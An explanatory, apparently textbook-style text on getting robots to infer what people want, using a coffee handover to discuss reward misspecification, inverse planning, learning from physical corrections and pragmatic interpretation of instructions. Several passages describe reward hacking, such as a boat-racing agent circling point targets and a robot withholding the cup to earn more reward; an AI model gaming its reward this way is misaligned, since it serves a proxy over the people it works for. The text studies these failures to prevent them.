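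Almost nobody writes a complete contract, which would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every possible situation. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting costs money, or because no court could check whether a condition had been met. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the design of rewards, and conclude that mistakes in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable.

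"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A removal man paid per box will walk round the vase. His contract doesn't mention vases either, but he knows that he might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this duty to avoid the vase implied terms. He and his employer can predict fairly well what a court, or the neighbours, would say about a broken vase.

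Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even the right way to treat the vase depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, the removal man should probably go straight through it. But the vase may be sacred to those patients, and they may believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. So the machine would need to predict what people around it would condemn in each case, and count their condemnation against an action.

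But implied terms cover only part of the coffee request, because much of what the woman wants isn't a norm. Nobody would condemn a waiter for turning the handle towards the arm in the sling the first time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning an individual's preferences as separate research problems, and the robot has to do both.

They also use coffee as an example. "Get coffee" is several tasks, including not hurting anybody in the break room, though a designer thinks of it as one. Some of these tasks are much easier to measure than others. Economists have found that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest, as when a school pays teachers by test scores and they focus on test preparation. Speed is easier to measure than a woman's comfort, so the engineer may get better results by rewarding speed less than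 he could.

### The coffee as a reward function

Suppose he starts with the simple reward used earlier, which gives 10 points when the cup arrives and subtracts half a point per second. The robot can hand over the cup in five ways. Each new column of scores adds one more penalty, and the highest score in each column is in bold. The figures are invented.

| Handover | Time | Speed only | Tilt penalty added | Blocked-handle penalty added | Fingers-in-cup penalty added |
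|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings the cup by its handle, tilting it 30 degrees | 2 s | **9** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds the handle and keeps the cup level | 4 s | 8 | **8** | 5 | 5 |
| Grips the rim, with fingertips in the coffee | 5 s | 7.5 | 7.5 | **7.5** | 4.5 |
| Grips the side and reaches past her face | 6 s | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| Grips the side and keeps its arm clear of her | 7 s | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

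When the reward counts only speed, the robot swings the cup and spills the coffee. The engineer deducts a tenth of a point for each degree of tilt. Now the robot keeps the cup level but holds it by the handle, so the woman has to take the hot side. He deducts 3 points for a blocked handle, and the robot picks the cup up by the rim with its fingertips in her coffee. He deducts 3 points for that as well, and the robot takes a short cut past her face. The handover she would have chosen, in the bottom row, never gets the highest score.

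Each courtesy takes the robot extra time, and its reward falls with every second. So the robot skips any courtesy that has no penalty for skipping it, or a penalty too small to outweigh the time saved.

The best-known version of this problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device's owner uses a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. He sets the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The owner doesn't think to exclude these plans because a human rescuer would never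 consider them.

Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the values by which the owner would judge the result. He accepts that a finite description of those values exists, but thinks it would be very long. His claim was about how much it takes to specify the goals a system should have, and in a note he added in 2024, he objected to people who read the story as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

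### Why one omission can be so costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of omission must end badly. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. For the coffee, these might include speed, levelness and a free handle. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a *proxy* for the person's real preferences, a score that rises with each feature it includes but leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

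If the robot settles in some final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the robot's score, so it couldn't have settled yet.

The person might still be better off overall if the gains were large enough. The main theorem gives the condition that rules this out. For any level of satisfaction, however low, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good for her must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, and some omitted feature can fall far enough, the robot will eventually leave her below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is also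 necessary for this guarantee. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds, because each further gain in speed is worth less to her while the robot keeps giving up something else to get it.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's well-being. The designer's satisfaction is the sum of these four features, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. These starting values are invented, and no feature can fall below zero. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system raises both together, the total climbs to 20, with all four features at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each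 about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who had checked the results when the total was 20 would have thought the proxy was working well.

A single cup of coffee only partly fits the model. The damage is limited, since the worst outcome is a scald and a ruined laptop. The robot also stops once the woman has the cup. And some requirements take no extra time, as picking up her cup is as quick as picking up her colleague's. The argument about the floor still applies wherever a requirement does take time, and more strongly to a more capable robot, because a clumsy one might never have discovered the short cut past her face.

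The best-known examples so far have been mild. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites examples from the 2010s and describes their results as typically benign, though unintended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. But the system could only move a boat in a game, so the mild result is weak evidence about machines that can do more.

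Adding features to the reward can also go wrong. Suppose the engineer encourages careful carrying by giving the robot a tenth of a point for each second it holds the cup level within the woman's reach. She asks for coffee once an hour. The robot earns about 10 points an hour if it hands the cup over promptly, but 360 if it never lets go. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which even a small reward for an intermediate step causes severe misalignment. Reaching the real goal brings a far larger reward at that moment, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by waiting at the intermediate step.

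One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to keep every omitted feature exactly as it was. A suitably chosen proxy can then rise only when the person is better off. But the robot would have to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed, and it can't hand over a cup without changing something.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot may greatly reduce one feature for a tiny gain in another, because her safest choice is then to switch it off at once. It works better if the robot never wastes resources. She can then name the features with the highest *sensitivity*. A feature's sensitivity is how much a small increase in it would please her, divided by how much of the limited resources that increase would use. Small changes will leave her better off, provided she revises the proxy before the robot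 has gone too far. She can't revise it while the coffee is in mid-air, but she can correct the robot before the next cup. Much research has therefore turned from writing rewards to learning them from people.

### When the weights change

Suppose the engineer penalises the short cut too, and the bottom row now scores highest. The next person's coffee comes in a paper cup with a tight lid and a cardboard sleeve. It won't spill when tilted, it has no handle to block, and the sleeve protects her fingers, so nearly all the penalties should now be zero. A two-second swing is the best handover, as long as the arm doesn't move fast enough to startle her, so the speed-only reward that led the arm to spill the first woman's coffee is about right here.

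So the engineer needs to know which facts should change the weights. Is the cup full, and is the coffee hot? Does the cup have a lid, or a handle? Is her right hand free, and her left? Is she standing? Is she in a hurry? Is there a laptop under the robot's arm? Does she know how hot the coffee is? Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. At one minute each, choosing the weights would take about 17 hours. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years of nonstop work.

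He could save most of this work if each fact always had the same effect, because ten facts would then need only ten adjustments. But one fact can change the effect of another. An empty cup can arrive any way up, unless the woman is holding a fresh pot of coffee. Whether her left hand is free matters much more if her right arm is in a sling.

### How far rules can still go

The task is easier than the figure of 1,024 suggests. Even if every pair of facts interacted, the engineer would have to decide only one set of ordinary weights, ten adjustments for single facts and 45 for pairs, or 56 things in all. He could reduce this further by penalising results instead of movements. A robot that can predict a spill from the level of the liquid, the lid and the tilt needs only a penalty for spilling, not separate weights for each combination of the three. This works well for spills and burns, which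 a robot can predict and measure, but less well for whether the woman felt crowded.

People's expectations also have much in common. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, observe that unstated expectations usually concern how to reach a goal rather than the goal itself. Most people who see a sleeping baby will move quietly, whatever they are fetching. Leahy and Siu list fifteen common expectations, drawn largely from psychology. For example, people expect others to move efficiently and smoothly, and to look at the thing they are dealing with. The list also includes the legal maxim that everything not forbidden is allowed, which the robot in the table followed.

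They suggest that designers check each expectation against each part of a robot, such as its motion planner or how it communicates. They have not yet tested whether this leads to fewer redesigns. They also warn that experts often fail to mention what they know best, so an engineer may have to watch a nurse work for a day as well as interview her.

Hard limits can prevent much of the danger without any knowledge of the particular person. If the engineer forbids the robot to tilt an open cup of liquid by more than ten degrees, turn a scalding surface towards somebody's hand, or bring its arm near anybody's face, that rules out three of the five handovers. Even with the speed-only reward, the worst the robot can then do is put its fingertips in her coffee, which is disgusting but won't seriously injure her. A rule that is too strict often does little harm, such as when it makes the robot carry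 an empty cup level to the dishwasher.

Some limits can keep the robot from completing its task. If a hot cup has no handle or sleeve, the robot can't hand it over without breaking the rule about scalding surfaces, so it needs another rule telling it to put the cup on the desk.

The best reason for optimism is that people learn these expectations from limited experience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Rakoczy and colleagues showing that children come to understand between the ages of two and three that a rule can apply in one context and not in another. Very young children also object, without prompting, when somebody breaks the rules of a game they have just learned. Since children learn without being taken through all 1,024 combinations, the expectations must have enough structure for a small child to pick up much of them, even if no adult could write them all down. But a child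 starts with advantages that the robot lacks. A hot cup hurts her hand, and she minds when somebody is cross with her for spilling it on them.

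## How can a machine infer what a person wants from what they do?

If the robot brings the coffee at a tilt, the woman may reach out and level the cup in its gripper. She still hasn't mentioned spilling, but the robot now has some evidence that she minds it. The robot can use that evidence through *inverse planning*, which means working out which goals would make a person's actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it.

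### From an action back to a reason

The method assumes that the better an action is for a person, the more often she takes it. It has four steps:

1. The robot lists the things the person might want and gives each a starting probability.
2. For each of these, it works out how much every available action would be worth to her.
3. It turns the values into probabilities: P(action | want) = exp(β × value of the action) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all the actions she could take.
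4. When she acts, it uses Bayes' rule to revise the starting probabilities.

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The number β (beta) describes how reliably people choose the better option. They choose at random when β is zero and almost never make a mistake when it is very large. The earlier calculation about the cooled coffee assumed how often people reach for the bare side of a cup, but the robot can use step 3 to calculate such figures.

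Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the woman cares about spilling and that she cares about speed. Levelling the cup is worth 2 to her if she cares about spilling, and −1 if she cares about speed, because it delays the coffee. Leaving the cup alone is worth 0 either way. (All these values are invented.) If β is 1, she levels the cup with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if she cares about spilling, and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27, if she cares about speed. She levels it, so the probability that she cares about spilling rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. Other values of β give other answers:

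| β | Chance she levels the cup if she cares about spilling | Chance she levels it if she cares about speed | Probability that she cares about spilling, once she has levelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 | 0.99 |

So β also determines how much the robot learns from a single action. When β is 0.2, the robot needs about four corrections to learn as much as it would from one when β is 1.

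The robot also learns from her doing nothing. With β at 1, the probability that she cares about spilling falls to 0.14 if she leaves the tilted cup alone. That is a bigger change than the correction produced, and the inference could easily be wrong. A woman with her arm in a sling may hate spills and still not reach out, because reaching hurts. If the effort takes 3 off the value of levelling the cup, leaving it at −1 or −4, the probability falls only to 0.43. The robot has to know how hard an action would be for her before it can conclude much from her not taking it.

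### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, moving around a wall towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, every step carried a penalty, so a sensible alien would take the shortest route.

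People judged the alien by what it could have done instead. In some animations the wall had a gap, and if the alien walked around the wall anyway, people thought it was unlikely to be heading for the goal that was quicker to reach through the gap. If the wall was solid, they learned much less from the same walk. Likewise, the woman taking the cup by its hot side suggests a preference only if the robot had left the handle free.

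Baker and colleagues compared several models, because a detour can have several explanations. In their example, a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. A model in which the goal never changes can explain the turn only as noise. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, compared with 0.93 for a model that allowed one stop on the way and 0.97 for a model in which goals occasionally change.

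A crude rule, which assumed that the alien wanted whatever it had last moved towards, did nearly as well, scoring 0.96. Most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal, so any reasonable method would have got them right. The rule failed when the last few steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. People used the earlier route, as did the models based on planning.

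The model with a fixed goal fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best with β at 2. The fixed-goal model needed a lower β because it allowed too few reasons for an action, so it could only explain some sensible behaviour as carelessness.

### The missing food truck

The maze models assumed that the alien knew the whole layout, so they couldn't represent a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind on a larger set of cases.

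In one experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns around and goes back to the Korean truck. Although the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

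The model reaches the same answer by multiplying four probabilities (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(beliefs, desires, what he sees, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | what he sees, old belief) × P(what he sees | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first factor is the rule that people take better actions more often, with a small penalty for each step. The second describes how the student changes his mind when he sees something new, and the third describes what is in his line of sight. The last contains the starting probabilities. The student would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese best. His whole walk makes sense only if he wanted Mexican food and had some hope of finding it.

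Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see which food cart was parked where. They knew which of the three carts the customer liked best, second best and least, and that either of the two he preferred might be closed. They had to infer each cart's location from his path alone. On one path, he sees what is in the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to the north. People concluded that his second choice was in the north and his favourite was in the west. The west cart must have been closed, or he would have stayed there. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

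| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True beliefs only | Any belief that differs from the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No effort | The cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | All mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without false beliefs was also worse at inferring desires, even though it still represented them. It can't explain why the student walked past the Korean truck to a spot with nothing he wanted, so it misjudges his tastes. Similarly, if a robot assumes that the woman knows her coffee is scalding, and she reaches for the bare side of the cup, it may infer that she doesn't mind the heat.

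The model based on motion cues matched people's beliefs about as well as the full model did. But for the motion-cue model, Baker and colleagues had to fit ten parameters to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model used the same principles in both experiments.

The researchers left out five further scenarios because no rational student would have behaved that way, so the results reveal little about how people interpret foolish behaviour. The student was also a cartoon with no real wants, so the experiments show that the model predicts what observers will think, but not that the observers are right. A robot needs to infer what the woman actually wants, and observers can all be wrong about that.

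### Learning from a push

Engineers usually call their version of this method *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a system to behave in ways that earn a high reward, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. In their paper on the mazes, Baker and colleagues use the two terms for the same idea and credit the engineering work to Ng and Russell, who published it in 2000. The two versions differ mostly in purpose. Psychologists want to explain how people judge each other, while engineers want a reward function that a robot can use to plan its own behaviour.

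To keep the problem manageable, engineers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as how level the cup is and how far it is from the laptop. The engineer in the earlier example himself chose the penalties for tilting and for blocking the handle. With inverse reinforcement learning, he would still choose the features, but the robot would estimate the weights from what people do, usually from demonstrations of the whole task.

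In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argue that when a person pushes a robot during a task, the robot should treat the push as evidence that its reward function is wrong, and learn from it before the task ends. In their example, a robot is carrying somebody's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that the mug would break if it fell, and the person pushes the arm down. Most robots that work near people use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring. The arm gives way to the push but returns to its original path when the person lets go, so she would have to hold it down all the way to the table.

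Their robot assumes that the person wants a path with a high reward, but doesn't want to push harder than necessary. For its model of how people choose, the team cites Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier paper on inferring goals. In principle, the robot should keep a probability for every possible set of weights and plan for all of them. An arm with seven joints can't do this fast enough to respond to a push, so the researchers made some approximations:

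1. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end where they were. It treats the result as the path the person wanted.
2. It adds up each feature along both paths. Call the totals Φ(wanted) and Φ(planned).
3. It looks for the single most probable set of weights, θ. These are the weights that maximise θ · Σ[Φ(wanted) − Φ(planned)] − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α, where the sum runs over all the corrections so far. The first part favours weights that make the wanted paths score higher than the planned ones. The second part keeps θ close to the starting weights, θ₀.
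4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues with the task.

Setting the derivative in step 3 to zero gives a simple update rule:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α[Φ(wanted) − Φ(planned)]

Suppose the robot scores its path 4 for closeness to the table, and the push changes this to 8. If α is 0.1, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.4. The robot then keeps the mug lower for the rest of the journey. As its plan becomes more like what she wants, the two paths differ less, so the weights settle.

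Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a real arm. The robot carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each. It ignored the cup's tilt, lifted it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. Participants had to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and it stayed closer to the correct path.

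The participants also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, where higher was better. The learning robot scored 5.1 for understanding what they wanted (compared with 1.7 for the other robot), 5.1 for how little effort it took to correct (compared with 1.25), and 4.8 for collaboration (compared with 1.8). But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

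In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot that learns from a person's pushes and compared it with one that bends its path after each push and keeps the bend, but doesn't change its reward function. This is a tougher comparison than with a robot that always goes back to the wrong path, which would be expected to need more pushing. The simulated person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other one needed more. Changing a weight in the reward function affects the whole plan rather than the part of the path that was pushed, so a robot that has learned to keep coffee low over one table will also keep it low over the next.

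The user study also made inference easier than it would be at the woman's desk. The researchers couldn't observe people's preferences directly, so they chose the right path themselves and showed it to the participants beforehand. The robot had only two features to weigh, speed and whichever one was wrong. The study shows that a robot can learn a preference from pushes when the preference is clear and the robot already has the right feature for it, but it doesn't test whether the robot can find out what somebody privately wants.

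### Which part of the push did she mean?

Pushing a robot arm is awkward, so when the woman pushes the coffee down towards the table, she may also tip the cup. Suppose closeness to the table rises from 4 to 8 as before, but levelness falls from 10 to 9. The update rule changes both weights, so the robot learns that she likes the cup low and cares slightly less about keeping it level.

As a simple remedy, Losey and colleagues tried having the robot update only the feature that each correction changed most. Here it would learn about the table and ignore the tilt. She can still correct the tilt with a later push.

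The first test used a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated all features at once, but only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. In a second user study, twelve people taught a real arm with both methods. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other the cup's angle was wrong too.

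When both the cup's angle and height were wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned better weights. In both tasks, it also made fewer changes in the wrong direction. People felt that it updated more correctly and that they had less to undo, but they didn't push any less. When only the height was wrong, the robot did better on the cup's angle but worse on its height. Losey and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the lowering.

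Neither version can learn all of her preferences about a handover. The method compares the shapes of paths, and Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different approach. So a push could teach the robot how low to keep the coffee, but not when to let go of the cup.

### Learning how she likes to take the cup

A robot can also learn from the way a person takes an object. The planner that had HERB hold a mug upside down did not account for how comfortable the mug would be to take. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers* (2018), Bestick, Pandya and colleagues had a robot estimate comfort for each person. They point out that a formula that suits the average person may not suit somebody whose age, injury or disability limits how they move.

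A robot handing someone an object can model her discomfort as a cost, the sum over her arm's joints of w × (angle − comfortable angle)². Each joint's weight w measures how much she minds moving it away from its comfortable angle. The robot must infer the weights and comfortable angles from how she takes the object. It offers the object in a pose that allows some arm positions and rules out others. The chance that she chooses a given position is exp(−cost) divided by the sum of exp(−cost) over all the positions the pose allows. The robot observes her choice and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the weights and comfortable angles.

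Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a man has a stiff shoulder. If he does, taking a cup with a high reach requires 3 units of effort and a low reach requires 1. If he doesn't, both require 1. The robot holds the cup where he can reach it either way, and he takes it low. The formula gives this choice a probability of 0.88 if his shoulder is stiff and 0.5 if it isn't, so the probability that it is stiff rises to 0.64. But if the robot holds the cup where he can only reach it high, he has to reach high whether or not his shoulder is stiff, so under this model the robot learns nothing about his shoulder, even if he winces.

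The robot has to decide which poses to offer. Bestick and colleagues compared two strategies. The passive robot always offers the pose it estimates will be most comfortable, and any learning is incidental. The active robot offers the pose that is predicted to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations of an arm with two joints, the active robot learned faster. The passive robot never got close to the right joint weights, even after many handovers, but it made the simulated person more comfortable while it was learning.

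The team also ran simulations with a realistic arm and a study with real people. They concluded that the advantage of active learning depends on the objects available, and that it causes a small but real loss of comfort. For most people, a few odd handovers may be worth years of better ones. For someone with a painful shoulder, the pose the robot would learn most from may hurt, so the passive robot would be the better choice.

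A robot with good starting assumptions would also make fewer odd handovers. *Affordance aware handovers with human arm mobility constraints* reports an online study in which 259 people with different levels of arm mobility judged several ways of handing things over. Their preferences were related to how well they could move their arms. A system trained on these preferences chose suitable handovers for new objects with an average accuracy of 90.8%. A robot that knows roughly how far a person can reach could start with what similar people prefer, then learn that person's own preferences.

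### Reasons the robot hasn't got

All these robots choose from explanations that somebody gave them. Suppose the woman pushes the arm aside because it is blocking her view of the screen, but the robot has features only for height, tilt and speed. If her push also lowers the arm a little, the robot will infer that she wants her coffee lower. It will then carry the cup low and keep blocking the screen.

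More pushes won't help if the robot keeps explaining them with the wrong features, but it can detect that its explanations are poor. If no set of weights would make her push sensible, either she is clumsy or the robot's features leave out her reason. In both cases the robot should learn less from the push, which it can do by lowering β. In the example with the levelled cup, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 reduced the probability from 0.77 to 0.57. Bobu and colleagues have proposed that robots adjust their confidence this way.

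This keeps the robot from learning something false, but it still can't account for the screen. The maze model with a fixed goal had the same problem, treating detours as noise when the alien had a reason for them. To learn such a reason, the robot needs a new feature. Losey and colleagues suggest that it could select features from a larger set or learn them itself, but in their studies the robot had at most three, all easy for people to understand.

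### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The formula with β assumes that people usually choose the best action, sometimes choose a slightly worse one, and rarely choose a terrible one. If that assumption holds and the engineer only gets β wrong, the damage is limited. In the example with the levelled cup, any β above zero makes the correction count as evidence that she cares about spilling. A wrong value makes the robot too confident or too cautious about that conclusion, but doesn't lead it to the opposite one.

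Consistent mistakes are more serious than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many corrections. If a person always pulls the cup towards herself while lowering it, the errors add up, and the robot becomes more and more certain that she wants the cup close to her body. A false belief can have the same effect. A woman who wrongly thinks her cup is empty may let the robot tilt it every morning until she looks inside, and the robot may become more certain that she doesn't mind the tilt.

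Engineers can deal with a consistent mistake, but only once someone has identified it. Updating one feature at a time helps with clumsy pushes, and the food-truck model allows for false beliefs. But people make so many kinds of mistakes that a list of them would soon run into the problem McCarthy had with listing everything that could go wrong with his rowboat.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

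It might seem that, with enough observations, a robot could work out a person's preferences and her typical mistakes at the same time. Consider three women who each level a tilted cup 88% of the time:

- One cares about spilling. Levelling the cup is worth 2 to her, and her β is 1.
- Another cares half as much but chooses more reliably. Levelling is worth 1 to her, and her β is 2.
- Another wants the coffee to spill. Levelling is worth −2 to her, but her β is −1, which means that she tends to choose whichever option is worse for her.

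The formula depends only on β multiplied by the value, which is 2 for all three women. If all their other values differ in the same way, they will behave identically in every situation, so the robot can't learn which woman it is watching, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general result that behaviour alone can't separate what people prefer from how they are irrational. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't get around this, because the descriptions of the woman who wants a spill and the woman who doesn't differ only by two minus signs.

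The difference matters as soon as the robot acts on its conclusion. If it concludes that the woman dislikes spills, it should keep the cup level, but if it concluded that she wants one, it would tip the coffee over her desk to help her.

The best reply to the proof is that nobody would take that explanation seriously, because people assume that others are mostly trying to get what they want and mostly succeeding. In their paper on the mazes, Baker and colleagues say that inferring goals from actions requires strong prior knowledge of what minds are like, and they include the same assumption in their models. An engineer can build this assumption into a robot by requiring β to be positive, which stops the robot from concluding that she wants a spill. The robot still can't tell whether she cares a lot or chooses carefully, but for a single cup of coffee it should do the same thing in both cases.

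The assumption helps less with ordinary human weakness. Suppose the woman makes herself a third cup of coffee most evenings and then lies awake. She may think the coffee is worth a bad night, or she may want to sleep but be unable to resist the coffee when the pot is in front of her. A positive β is consistent with both explanations, because in neither case does she always act against her own interests. A robot that went by her behaviour would have the third cup ready every evening. To find out whether she wants that, it needs other evidence, such as her asking it one morning not to bring her any more coffee after dinner.

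## How can a machine work out what an instruction means, and when should it ask?

A woman who tells her robot not to bring her coffee after dinner gives it better evidence of what she wants than months of watching her would, but the robot still has to work out what she meant. She may or may not have meant to include decaf, and she probably wasn't thinking of the evenings when she skips dinner to finish a report. *Pragmatic inference* means working out what a speaker means from the words, what the speaker could have said instead, and the situation. People do this so easily that they rarely notice how much the words leave out.

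### How hearers get more than the words

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating, and his maxims describe what cooperation involves. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, say only what they have reason to believe, stay relevant, and be clear.

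In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by a car that obviously won't go tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. Her remark would be no help if the garage were shut, so he concludes, as she expects him to, that she thinks it is open, even though she hasn't said so. Grice called a meaning that hearers work out this way a *conversational implicature*. A speaker can cancel one without contradicting herself, for instance by adding that the garage may close on Sundays.

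Grice thought the maxims applied to any joint activity. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A cook mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, which would be useful only later. So the woman relies on the maxims twice, first when she counts on the robot to interpret her words as those of a cooperative speaker, and then when she counts on it to hand over the cup as a cooperative helper would.

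When a person tells a robot "Hand me that cup of coffee", she takes for granted that it will keep the cup upright. That assumption is part of the background that Searle described. It isn't an implicature, because she isn't hinting at it. Grice's reasoning is more useful for deciding which cup she means, whether she wants it now, and whether the robot should put it in her hand or on the desk.

### A listener who thinks about the speaker

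Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). They showed people three simple shapes and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word, such as "blue". People's bets came close to the model's predictions. Researchers now call it the *rational speech act model*, and usually write it as three formulas:

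1. A literal listener knows only which objects the words fit. L₀(object | words) ∝ P(object) if the words are true of the object, and 0 if they aren't.
2. A speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object without much effort. S(words | object) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(object | words) − cost of the words]).
3. A pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the words to the object. L₁(object | words) ∝ S(words | object) × P(object).

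The speaker's formula applies the exp(β × value) rule from inverse planning to talking instead of reaching. The number α measures how reliably she picks the better words, as β did for actions.

Suppose there are two cups on the desk, a plain one and one with a lid. The woman can say "the cup", which fits both, or "the lidded cup", which fits only one. The robot initially considers her equally likely to want either cup, α is 1, and there is no penalty for using more words.

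| | Plain cup | Lidded cup |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probabilities on hearing "the cup" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Literal listener's probabilities on hearing "the lidded cup" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this cup says "the cup" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this cup says "the lidded cup" | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pragmatic listener's probabilities on hearing "the cup" | **0.75** | **0.25** |

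If she wants the plain cup, she can only say "the cup", so she says it with probability 1. If she wants the lidded cup, a literal listener would pick it half the time on hearing "the cup" and every time on hearing "the lidded cup". She therefore uses the two phrases in the ratio 0.5 to 1, which gives "the cup" a probability of 0.33. When the robot hears "the cup", it gives the plain cup a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.33), or 0.75, because she would probably have mentioned the lid if she had wanted the lidded one.

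A more careful speaker makes this inference stronger. With α at 4, the probability of the plain cup is 0.94. The effort of saying an extra word weakens the inference. If that effort is set at 0.7 for "lidded", she will say "the cup" about half the time even when she wants the lidded one, and the probability of the plain cup is only 0.67.

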